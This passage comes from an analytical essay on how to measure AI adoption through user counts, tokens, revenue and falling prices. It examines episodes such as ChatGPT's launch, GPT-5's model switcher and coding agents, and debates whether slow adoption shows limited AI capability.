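Price is a more serious objection. IBM's first personal computer cost more than $1,500, and a household that wanted the internet needed a computer as well as a subscription. ChatGPT was free to anyone who already had both. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the comparison with the personal computer for this reason and because it ignores hours of use. Accounting for how often people use each technology narrows the gap. About a quarter of employed adults used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM's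 launch. A little over three years after ChatGPT's launch, 28 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a week. Offices had computers before 1981, so the 1984 figure overstates how quickly the personal computer spread, but AI's lead on this measure is still too small to support a claim of record speed.

Free apps are closer to ChatGPT in price, and ChatGPT did reach 100 million users sooner than Instagram or Spotify. But newer products can reach a fixed number of users more easily because more people are online. Roughly 2 billion people were online when Instagram launched in 2010, compared with more than 5 billion in 2022, so 100 million was a much smaller share of possible users for ChatGPT. Instagram also depended on network effects, unlike ChatGPT. Threads, a social network that Meta launched in 2023, passed 100 million sign-ups in five days because people could join with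 their existing Instagram accounts. Its faster growth was not evidence that social networks were improving faster than AI.

If adoption means at least occasional use, AI has probably spread faster than earlier household technologies, but the case is much weaker for regular use at work. Appel and colleagues attribute the speed to how useful AI already is, how easy it is to use and how well it runs on existing computers and networks, and they say rapid improvement reinforces all three.

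### Tokens

Token counts capture intensity, which user counts miss. They rise when there are more users or when each user generates more:

tokens = users × tokens per user

In October 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's token volume had grown 50-fold since its developer conference in November 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the number of ChatGPT users grew 2.5 to 3 times over the same period, which implies that tokens per user grew 17 to 20 times. Because these two factors multiply, their shares of the growth can be compared using logarithms. New users account for 23 to 28 percent (ln 2.5/ln 50 to ln 3/ln 50), and the increase in tokens per user accounts for the rest.

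Tokens per user can grow 17-fold without the average person using ChatGPT 17 times as much, because the figure is the number of messages per user times the number of tokens per message. If users sent three times as many messages and each had six times as many tokens, tokens per user would grow 18-fold. Tokens per message rise when someone pastes in a whole contract instead of asking a one-line question, or when OpenAI changes a model so that it gives longer answers. Altman also didn't say whether the total covered text going into the models, text coming out or both. It covered all of OpenAI's systems, including software that other companies had built on its models, and one such program can process more text than thousands of people typing.

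Thinking models have made token counts harder to interpret, because their long reasoning can multiply the tokens used on a single question. If that reasoning leads to a better answer, the extra tokens reflect a gain in capability, but a badly designed model could use just as many. Conversely, a company that teaches its model to reach the same answer with half the reasoning will see its token count fall. Laboratories also use their own products, and Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

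Token counts are more informative when an analyst can follow the same customers over time. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT Enterprise produced about seven times as many tokens in March 2026 as in June 2025. For firms that had adopted it by June 2025, it produced nearly four times as many. Those firms therefore accounted for almost half of the increase, which a count of adopting firms would have missed. Use also accelerated in early 2026 among early and late adopters at the same time, which suggests a change in the product or the wider market. If firms had simply been getting used to the tool, their use would have accelerated at different times.

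Data on which models customers choose can be better evidence of quality. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest one within two months. These customers could have stayed with the old model, so they presumably found the new one better, though the switch doesn't show by how much. Among Google's customers, by contrast, Gemini 2.0 Flash remained the most used Gemini model after several versions of Gemini 2.5 had come out, although its share fell from 100 percent to under half in about a month.

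### Revenue

Revenue is harder to inflate than a user count, because somebody has to pay. It has three factors:

revenue = users × use per user × price

AI companies usually report *annualized revenue*, which is revenue from a recent period, typically a month, scaled up to a year. OpenAI's was $13 billion in August 2025, $19 billion in mid-December and $25 billion by early 2026. Anthropic reported about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and more than $5 billion that August, and Stanford HAI puts the company's figure at $19 billion by early 2026. These figures come from company statements and press reports, and Stanford HAI treats them as a guide to direction rather than precise measurements.

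Growth rates calculated from so few points are unreliable. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that OpenAI's revenue was growing 4.3-fold a year, and later judged the December figure roughly on trend. But the rise from $13 billion in August to $19 billion in December implies 3.7-fold annual growth if the first figure is for the end of August, and 2.8-fold if it is for the beginning. Either rate is extremely fast for a company of this size, but the data can't show whether growth was slowing.

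Users and revenue can give very different impressions of the same companies. In the March 2026 poll, Ipsos (2026) found that 31 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT in the past week and 3 percent had used Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had about a tenth of OpenAI's users but three-quarters of OpenAI's revenue, or about eight times as much revenue per weekly American user. This ratio is rough because the revenue is worldwide and much of Anthropic's comes from use by businesses' staff and software, which a consumer poll can miss. Still, the gap shows that neither users nor revenue is a good measure of the relative capability of the two companies' models.

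Most of OpenAI's revenue also came from a small share of its users. In July 2025 it had 35 million consumer subscribers, about one in twenty of its users. At $20 a month or more, they paid at least $8.4 billion a year, or 70 percent of the company's revenue at the time. OpenAI could have doubled its free users without earning more from subscriptions, or raised its revenue by about 70 percent by persuading another one in twenty users to pay.

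Because most people pay nothing, revenue also understates what AI is worth to them. Stanford HAI reports a study in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users how much they would have to be paid to give up all generative AI for a month. The average rose from $98 in 2025 to $125 in early 2026, and the number of users rose from 95 million to 115 million. The total value therefore rose by 54 percent, to $172 billion a year. The median user would have accepted $11.40, so a minority who value AI very highly account for most of the total. The median had more than tripled in a year, from $3.40. Better models could explain that increase, but so could people finding more uses for the models they already had.

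### Falling prices

The price in the revenue equation is falling unusually fast. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This decline takes technical progress, in the form of better chips and more efficient models, but it measures the cost of a fixed level of capability. It could continue for some time even if the best models stopped improving.

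Suppose a law firm would pay up to $1 to have AI summarize a deposition, but a model that can do it well costs $5 per document, so the firm doesn't buy. A year later the same quality costs 38 cents, and the firm sends the model every deposition it has. Its use has grown from nothing to thousands of documents without any advance in the most capable models. Falling costs affect consumers differently, because they pay a fixed subscription or nothing at all. When last year's best model becomes cheap to run, a company can give it to free users, which improves the product most people use even if the company hasn't built anything more capable since.

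In the threshold model, if cost falls 13-fold a year, its logarithm falls at a rate *f* of ln 13, or about 2.6 per year. If capability stays constant and thresholds are as spread out as in the fast-improvement history (*s* = 1), adoption rises from 10 to 90 percent in 2 ln 9/2.6, or about 1.7 years. Falling prices alone could therefore produce an adoption curve more than twice as steep as those in that example.

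Falling prices also make revenue a poor measure of how much AI people use. If a company's revenue triples in a year and its customers keep buying the same level of capability at a thirteenth of the price, they are buying 39 times as much. If they all move instead to newer, better models at the old price, they are buying only three times as much. Most companies probably have customers of both kinds.

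Appel and colleagues found that businesses were not very sensitive to price. The tasks they most often used Claude for through Anthropic's API tended to cost more than less common ones, and the researchers concluded that capability matters more than cost. However, this compares different tasks at one point in time. Businesses may spend more on programming than on answering emails because programming is worth more to them, but they might still use far more of both if prices fell. A better test would be to cut the price of a single model and see how much its use increases.

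Cheaper models have a limited effect on adoption by firms, which must also make complementary investments. If AI fees are a tenth of what a law firm must spend to adopt AI, a 13-fold fall in those fees cuts the total by about 9 percent. The same price cut can therefore sharply increase use among software developers, who can switch models by changing a line of code, while barely changing the share of law firms that adopt AI.

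## When AI use jumped or stalled, had capability changed?

User counts alone can't show why AI use rose, but the timing of the rise sometimes can, as when a company suddenly makes an old model free. Economists call such an event a *natural experiment* because circumstances, rather than a researcher, changed one cause and left the others roughly the same. To study jumps in AI use this way, we need to know when the capability first existed, when access or the interface changed, and when use rose. These dates can only identify a trigger, such as the lockdowns that increased video calling.

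### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It made the chatbot by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). Developers could already build on these models through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. In a January 2023 interview, Sam Altman guessed that the model had been in the API for about ten months (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*).

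Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, interviewed four of the people who built it. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman said that ChatGPT's raw capabilities on standard benchmarks didn't differ substantially from those of earlier models. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said it was not fundamentally more capable. The scientist Liam Fedus said the team had added some conversational data and adjusted the training a little, and that the data helped a lot. The other changes were that ChatGPT was free and that anyone could use it by typing into a web page.

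The team had a reason to play down what was new, because it had justified the release partly by saying that GPT-3.5 was already out and seemed safe enough. But OpenAI's staff also behaved as if they had built nothing remarkable. Some bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023), but a million people tried it in five days.

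Leike did think ChatGPT was better at doing what people wanted, which he called "amazing progress", and Schulman said it inferred a user's intent more readily. A test in which ordinary people typed vague requests would probably have shown a bigger gain than the benchmarks did. Capability had changed, but only slightly compared with the public response.

The ten months when few people used the model are also weak evidence about demand. Altman said OpenAI had kept urging developers to build a chatbot, but none quite did. However, a reader of the transcript replied that OpenAI had long prohibited most of the interesting uses of chatbots. According to another reply, Anthropic had trained a very similar conversational model much earlier but kept it for research, so the public could not adopt it.

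The estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million users after two months may be far too high. Willison trusted a New York Times figure of more than 30 million more, because it came from people who knew the company's data. Even 30 million users is an enormous response to a model that was most of a year old. OpenAI already had a far more capable model, GPT-4, but didn't release it until March 2023, so the largest improvement of that winter contributed nothing to ChatGPT's first 30 million users. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* cites METR time horizons of 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and five minutes for GPT-4.

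### Reasoning models, August 2025

The "thinking" models that ChatGPT's users long ignored are also called *reasoning models*. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024 (Willison, 2025). GPT-5 followed on August 7, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), GPT-5 has a switcher that sends each question to a fast model or a reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard.

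Three days later, Altman published figures that Willison (2025) reposted. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, it had risen from 7 to 24 percent.

The Plus figures are more informative. Free users had little access to the best models before, so their increase could reflect either better access or the new default. Plus subscribers could already pick a reasoning model from a menu, but on a typical day 93 percent of them didn't. Curiosity about a new release may have inflated the figures for the first three days, but it is unlikely to have more than tripled the use of a feature subscribers were already paying for.

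The best models hadn't improved enough that week to explain the jump. Wildeford reports in *GPT-5* that GPT-5 scored about the same as Google's and xAI's models on PhD-level science questions, failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on a test of abstract puzzles, and improved on difficult mathematics in line with the existing trend. His subtitle calls it "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people". Someone who had only used ChatGPT's default model could truthfully say that AI got much better in August, but most of that improvement was already available in other models.

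OpenAI partly reversed the change on December 11, 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that it stopped switching models automatically for free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan, and gave them the fast version of GPT-5.2 by default. If the switcher caused the rise in August, these users' reasoning use should have fallen that week, even though OpenAI's models had improved since the summer. Daily figures for December would be better evidence than the ones Altman published, because excitement about a launch can't explain a fall.

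### A disappointing launch

Many people took the same release as a sign that AI progress was slowing. New Scientist wrote that GPT-5's "modest gains" suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport mentions that more than 4,000 users signed a petition to bring back the previous model, GPT-4o, and asks whether AI might stay about as good as it was for a while. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

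Much of the anger was about the product. Fortune (2025) reports that users had lost models they treated as therapists, friends or romantic partners, and that many people blamed the switcher for poor answers. Altman admitted to Platformer that OpenAI had "screwed some things up in the rollout". Yet the company's revenue from developers roughly doubled in the first 48 hours. The petition and the developers' spending would have led forecasters to opposite conclusions about the model.

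Obsolete argues that critics compared GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, but had compared GPT-4 with technology from years earlier. On METR's estimates at the time, the time horizon grew 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete concedes that this suggests a relative slowdown, but the second interval was also shorter, at 29 months compared with 34. These figures imply that growth was slightly faster after GPT-4, with the time horizon doubling every 6.1 months rather than every 6.7. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* similarly found that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before.

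The critics were right that GPT-5 was only slightly better than its competitors. That is evidence that OpenAI had lost much of its lead, which can happen when rivals improve quickly.

### Meta AI's billion users

Meta AI's reported billion monthly users are the clearest case of default distribution, which Epoch AI thinks probably explains the figure. An assistant inside apps with three billion users would reach a billion if a third of them opened it once a month, whether or not they found the answer useful.

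If the model's quality had drawn people to Meta AI, it should also do well where they can easily choose another assistant. In Epoch AI's late-2025 poll of American voters, 35 percent had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24 percent had used Gemini, with Meta AI far behind both. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Meta is strongest in countries where WhatsApp dominates messaging. A single worldwide total also can't show how use changed when Meta added the assistant. To test the explanation properly, Meta would have to publish each country's use in the weeks before and after the assistant was added there.

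### Coding agents after November 2025

Coding agents are programs that let a model edit files, run the code and fix its own mistakes. They are the strongest case that a better model can set off a jump in use, because the product was already available when the better model came out. Anthropic introduced its agent, Claude Code, on February 24, 2025, and released the model Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025.

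In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) writes that he didn't use Claude Code daily before Opus 4.5 because he had to correct it too often. With Opus 4.5, the result was generally right the first time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, also from November, had a similar effect on its agent, Codex. A redesign of Claude Code couldn't have improved Codex, so better models are the more natural explanation for both.

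Other programmers report much the same change. Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, wrote in the New York Times that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades. These reports are better evidence than general enthusiasm because they compare the same kind of work before and after the change. But they come from people who read and quote one another, and they disagree about which models mattered. Montalenti (2026), in *It's official*, credits Sonnet 4.5, which METR had measured by the end of September 2025, and Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, so the change may have taken several months.

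METR's tests don't show an unusual leap in November. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's new coding model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged that to be on trend. Opus 4.5, released 109 days after GPT-5, had an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, 2.1 times GPT-5's. That implies a doubling in about 101 days, which is between the 89-day and 131-day doubling times METR found for recent models. Epoch AI does find that capability growth accelerated, but in April 2024 on its own index and October 2024 on METR's measure, both more than a year before programmers reported their turning point.

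Steady improvement can cause a sudden change in use if many people have similar thresholds. Suppose a bug takes a programmer 60 minutes to fix by hand. Giving it to an agent takes 10 minutes of instructions and checking. If the agent fails, the programmer spends 40 minutes undoing the damage and then 60 fixing the bug by hand. When the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time is

10 + 100(1 − *p*) minutes

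If the agent succeeds 45 percent of the time, using it takes 65 minutes on average, which wastes time. At 60 percent, the average falls to 50 minutes, and every programmer with similar work has a reason to switch to the agent. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison similarly describes the November models as incremental improvements that crossed an "invisible line" between often making mistakes and being reliable enough for daily work.

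Adoption data fit this account but can't confirm it. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for traces that agents leave, such as a credit as co-author of a change. Its January version estimated that 15.85 to 22.60 percent of projects had used an agent. A revised version put the range at 22.20 to 28.66 percent on February 21, 2026. The range rose by about six percentage points, although the two versions cover slightly different sets of projects. According to the study, coding agents were already catching on very quickly in the first half of 2025, so the November models sped up or sustained an existing rise.

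*Agentic Very Much* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a follow-up found more than twice as much adoption in newer projects. New projects have no established way of working to change, and some may exist only because an agent made them easy to start, so the comparison doesn't show how many existing projects switched. Use also varied widely among projects that contained agent-related files. In the original data, agents had contributed to more than a fifth of the changes in only 17.8 percent of them. By December 2026, Amplifying (2026) found signs of agent use in about the same percentage of 1,990 recent proposals to change public code, but a single snapshot can't show when the increase happened. A weekly count of agent-written changes in a fixed set of projects would be the most useful evidence, because it would show whether growth sped up after November 24.

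Several other things happened at about the same time. Fowler and Willison note that the Christmas holidays gave busy programmers time to experiment. Claude Code's interface kept improving, and Montalenti credits it along with the models. He also found over 1,000 mentions of Claude Code in stories on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, in the first six weeks of 2026, compared with 100 in six weeks of the previous May and June. The holidays can explain why people tried the agents in December, but not why they kept using them once back at work. The publicity probably helped too, but much of it came after the models and may have resulted from people's success with them. Better models were probably the main trigger, though nobody has measured how much of the increase they caused.

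Willison counts two more turning points in the following year. The first came in June and July 2026, when models such as Claude Fable 5 arrived that could pursue a goal by trying one approach after another. The second was a large improvement in 3D modeling and game design in September and October. Progress didn't have to speed up three times to produce three turning points in a year. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, enough to cross many thresholds for different kinds of work. Turning points are also hard to recognize at the time. In late November, Willison was getting a great deal done with Claude Fable 5.2 but still couldn't decide whether it marked another one.

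Access to Fable 5 also changed while its capability presumably stayed the same. US export controls forced it offline three days after Anthropic released it in June, and it returned on July 1. Records of what its users did during the gap would show how many went back to older models and how many did less.

### The flat autumn of 2025

Use can also stall while capability grows. In polling by Blue Rose Research, the share of American voters who used AI tools at least once or twice a week was 36.5 percent in June and July 2025, 37.0 percent from mid-July to August, and 38.9 percent in November. Epoch AI calls this essentially flat. If each poll had 2,000 respondents, the whole increase would be within the margin of error.

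GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out between the first poll and the last. Google's Gemini 3 Pro set a new high on Epoch AI's index on November 18, possibly too late to affect the final poll. Someone who judged AI progress by weekly use would have concluded that very little had happened since June.

One explanation is that the Americans most interested in AI were already using it. Epoch AI had expected slower growth in rich countries, where 30 percent of internet users used ChatGPT weekly by mid-year. Daily users in India had grown sevenfold over the past year. Another possibility is that most people had little use for the improvements. In Epoch AI's poll, 58 percent of AI users had used it to look up information in the past week, and 18 percent for technical tasks. A model that can complete a four-hour programming job may be no better at recommending a vacuum cleaner, although Epoch AI notes that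 models good at coding tend to be good at finding information too.

The question also couldn't detect some of the changes that occurred. A subscriber who began using reasoning models in August, or a programmer who moved from a chatbot to an agent, counted as a weekly user before and after. Counting days of use might not have helped much. A Slashdot summary of OpenAI's research reports that long-term ChatGPT users' daily activity had been level since June, and that almost all recent growth came from new sign-ups.

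### What the timing can separate

When use rises soon after a new model appears in an otherwise unchanged product at the same price, better capability is the most likely cause, especially if use of rival products also rises after their models improve. When people start using an old model just after it becomes free, easier to reach or the default, access is the better explanation, and use should fall again if the company reverses the change. If publicity is the cause, use should rise with attention, even without a new model. Word of mouth should make use of an unchanged product spread gradually through groups of people who know one another.

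The timing of a jump in use does little to identify its cause when several things change at once. Use of OpenAI's agent tools rose about 2.5 times in the week after it released GPT-5.6, according to The Next Web (2026). But OpenAI (2026) began offering the model in ChatGPT on July 9, the same day it launched a new product, ChatGPT Work, and Altman repeatedly reset users' limits to encourage adoption. The five main episodes are easier to interpret, though some are clearer than others.

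| Episode | When the capability existed | When access or the interface changed | When use responded | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Early 2022, apart from the final conversational training | November 30, 2022 | Within five days | Free and easy access to a model that was already good enough |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | August 7, 2025 | Within three days | Automatic switching |
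| Meta AI | Unclear | When Meta added it to each app | A billion monthly users reported by December 2025 | Default distribution, without before-and-after data |
| Coding agents | Around November 2025 | February 2025 for Claude Code, with later improvements | Early growth in 2025, then a reported jump from December | Models becoming reliable enough, helped by holidays and publicity |
| Weekly use in the US | Rising from June to November 2025 | August 2025 for GPT-5's switcher | Almost no change by November | Few new users left to attract, or gains that most people didn't need |

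## Does slow adoption show that AI is less capable than tests suggest?

Between June and November 2025, AI models kept improving on tests while the share of American voters who used AI each week hardly changed. One possible explanation is that the tests are misleading. The argument is that firms would give AI far more work if it could do what its scores suggest. This reverses the inference from rapid adoption to rapid progress and has some of the same problems, but there are better arguments that the tests are misleading.

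### The hiring comparison

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made the best-known case that firms outside software get little value from AI because models lack the necessary abilities. He dismisses the common explanation, that any technology takes a long time to spread, as "cope". Firms hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to tell from bad ones and a bad hire is costly. Patel argues that an AI as able as a human employee would be much easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and learn from its other copies, and a firm that had vetted one copy could start as many more as it liked. Companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on such workers. They spend a tiny fraction of that on AI, so Patel concludes that the models are nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers.

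Patel thinks the main ability AI models lack is learning on the job. At a dinner, a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objects that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when a human employee picks these things up at work. He adds that AI companies are paying for training environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which would be pointless if AI could soon learn such skills on the job.

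The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Patel quotes, compares AI to immigrants. He argues that skilled and entrepreneurial immigrants fit into an economy almost immediately, and that an AI that could do what they do would too. A commenter on the essay *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* similarly argues that integrating AI should take decades if it is like earlier technologies, but years, months or even weeks if it is like a capable newcomer looking for work. Another reader asked whether the median immigrant integrates that fast. Someone can find odd jobs within weeks of arriving, but a foreign-trained doctor may need years to get a license, however skilled they are.

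In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), Byrnes writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he says doesn't exist yet. He defines it as AI that can do by itself what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running a company. Patel expects AGI within a decade or two. Neither infers from today's slow adoption that progress will be slow.

### Delays with easy tools

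Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that the models' capability is growing on one fast exponential and that their diffusion through the economy follows on another. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

His example was Claude Code. It is very easy to set up, yet individual developers and young startups adopt it many months before a large food company does. At the large company, the tool has to pass legal, security and compliance reviews. Executives have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to managers how to roll it out to 3,000 developers.

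This is useful evidence because the startup and the food company can buy the same model, so differences in access don't explain the delay. The agent may do worse on the food company's older and messier code, which could explain part of the delay. But a delay of several months is too short to explain why AI companies earn so little compared with knowledge workers.

Much smaller obstacles can also leave capability unused. ChatGPT's paying subscribers rarely used reasoning models until OpenAI made ChatGPT switch to them automatically. Some subscribers probably had no need for them, but the jump in use suggests that people don't quickly find and use everything a model can do.

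Amodei also conceded part of Patel's case. He said deployment was blocked partly because models weren't yet reliable enough at operating a computer, although their score on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in a year and a quarter. When Patel mentioned people who think AGI is basically here and only diffusion is holding it back, Amodei said he didn't believe that.

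Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to arrive slowly however fast capability rises, put much more weight on diffusion. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation and other outside constraints remain the bottlenecks. In competitive fields such as law, they expect the gains to lead to an arms race. If AI halves the time needed to draft a motion, for example, both sides may file twice as many, and the case takes as long as before. On this view, slow results are very weak evidence of how good a model is.

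Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, disputes that adoption is slow. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor for the AI Futures Project, argues that they look at the most cautious institutions when the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. A hospital that wants software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, needs long meetings, a contract, technical staff and training sessions, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask it to check it. If Alexander is right, there isn't much slow adoption to explain. He also thinks the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and militaries, so an average firm's caution matters less.

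Alexander cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a much lower figure from an American Medical Association survey. In 2024, about 12 percent of doctors in that survey said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Clinical decisions can involve much more than diagnosis, but the gap is so wide that the respondents probably differed too. Neither figure measures how often doctors used the chatbot or whether it changed what they did.

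Slow adoption can be good evidence that a technology needs to improve, as it was with steam. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and it took about a century for steam to power ships and locomotives. *Big tech transitions are slow* explains that Newcomen's engine produced a back-and-forth motion that was good for pumping water but couldn't easily turn a wheel. It also burned so much fuel that it paid only where energy was cheap, and even James Watt's later engine was too heavy for a locomotive. In other cases the main obstacle lies elsewhere, as with electric motors in factories, where it was the buildings. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that institutions may be slow to adopt AI but argues that this is evidence about the institutions, not about AI, which is too strong as a general rule.

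### Testing the argument

Patel's argument has four steps:

1. An AI that could do a knowledge worker's job would be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee.
2. Firms hire people readily, so they would adopt such an AI quickly.
3. AI companies would then earn revenue comparable to the wages of the people whose work it did.
4. They earn far less than that, so today's AI can't do those jobs.

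AI companies do earn far less than knowledge workers, though Patel exaggerates when he puts the gap at four orders of magnitude. He says knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of a little under $30 billion. If wages are $30 trillion, they are about 1,000 times that revenue, a gap of three orders of magnitude.

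It is much less clear that revenue would approach wages if AI could do the work, because competition pushes the price of AI toward the cost of running it, which can be far below what a person would charge. If AI could do everything that an employee paid $100,000 a year does, and competition brought the price down to $1,000, replacing every knowledge worker would bring in $300 billion a year, or about ten times what the two companies were earning. The low price alone would account for a factor of 100 in the 1,000-fold gap between wages and revenue. Customers might buy much more work at that price, which would raise revenue, but nobody knows by how much.

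The ratio of revenue to wages is the product of three unknowns:

revenue / wages = *c* × *h* × *r*

Here *c* is the share of knowledge work that AI can do, *h* is the share of that work that firms hand over to it, and *r* is the price of AI as a fraction of the wage for the same work. In late 2025 the ratio was about 0.001. If AI cost a tenth as much as people (*r* = 0.1), that ratio could mean that AI was able to do 2.5 percent of the work and firms handed over 40 percent of that, or that it was able to do 40 percent and firms handed over 2.5 percent of that. If we assume that firms hand over everything AI can do and pay full wages for it, the revenue implies that AI could do only about 0.1 percent of the work.

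Patel points out that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so comparing a model with the median worker exaggerates what it can earn. But if matching the median worker adds little value, low revenue doesn't show that models fall short of the median worker.

Even if AI could do all knowledge work and AI companies could charge full wages for it, their revenue would take time to catch up with those wages. Amodei guesses that an extremely capable AI might let revenue grow three- to tenfold a year, which would be unprecedented for companies of that size. Starting from $30 billion, revenue would take three years to reach $30 trillion at the tenfold rate and more than six at the threefold rate. For most of that time, an observer could wrongly conclude from the gap between revenue and wages that AI couldn't do the work.

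Supply can also limit revenue. Data centers take a year or two to build, so AI companies have to guess how much computing power they will need. Amodei said that if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and its revenue came to only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. A company that takes this risk seriously will buy less computing power than it would need to meet its most optimistic forecast. If demand then reaches that forecast, the company won't be able to serve all of it.

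The comparison with hiring is most convincing for an AI that can take over an entire job. A new employee learns the role, asks questions and gradually needs less help. If a model can do only 40 percent of the tasks, someone has to work out which ones, supply the right documents, check the results and do the rest. The reorganization that delayed the gains from office computers is a better guide than hiring to how long that takes.

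Models need this supervision partly because their capabilities are limited. A model that reliably detected its own mistakes would need less checking, and firms could adopt it with fewer changes. So it is often impossible to say exactly how much of the slow adoption is due to the model and how much is due to the firm.

Patel's argument is good evidence that AI in late 2025 couldn't replace most knowledge workers outright, which Amodei and Byrnes don't dispute. It is much weaker evidence about how much of a knowledge worker's job AI could do. It also concerns only the level of capability, not how fast it was growing. Patel writes that models are getting more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict.

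Patel's experience with his own podcast is better evidence than the industry's revenue. In the interview with Amodei, he said he had spent years trying to build AI tools for tasks such as finding the best clips in a transcript. The models did perhaps "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he couldn't coach them to improve as he would a human employee, so he still hired people. Patel knows the technology well and doesn't need a legal department's permission to use it, so slow diffusion is not a plausible explanation for why he still hired people. However, this is only one case, and the models have improved since.

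### Whole projects

Researchers can measure capability without relying on adoption by giving models real work and having people judge the results. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) describes GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in September 2025. In blind comparisons on 220 tasks, judges rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than a human expert's 47.6 percent of the time.

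The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects.

Cautious firms can't explain the gap between 47.6 and 2.5 percent, because neither test depends on adoption. One important difference between the tests is that a freelance project usually combines many pieces of work that all have to be right. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would complete a ten-step project without an error only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* similarly contrasts METR's self-contained test tasks with real tasks, which come bundled together and depend on context.

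Judged by the *Remote Labor Index*, Patel was right about how capable AI was when he wrote in December 2025. Someone who relied on GDPval alone would have been far too optimistic about AI's ability to complete whole projects.

The best score on the same index then rose more than 16-fold in 13 months. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The low revenue of late 2025 was consistent with this growth but did not indicate it, so a forecaster who took that revenue as a sign of slow progress would have been badly wrong.

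The new score also supports Amodei's view that diffusion follows capability. Fable 5.2 had nearly double the score of Opus 5.5 on the day it came out, before most firms could have used it. However, a score of 41.3 percent on freelance projects doesn't show that AI can do 41.3 percent of knowledge work. Clients usually write a brief for a freelancer and supply the necessary files, because the freelancer doesn't know the business. Much of an employee's value comes from knowing things that nobody has written down, and Patel thinks AI can't learn this part of the job.

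### Epoch AI's own work

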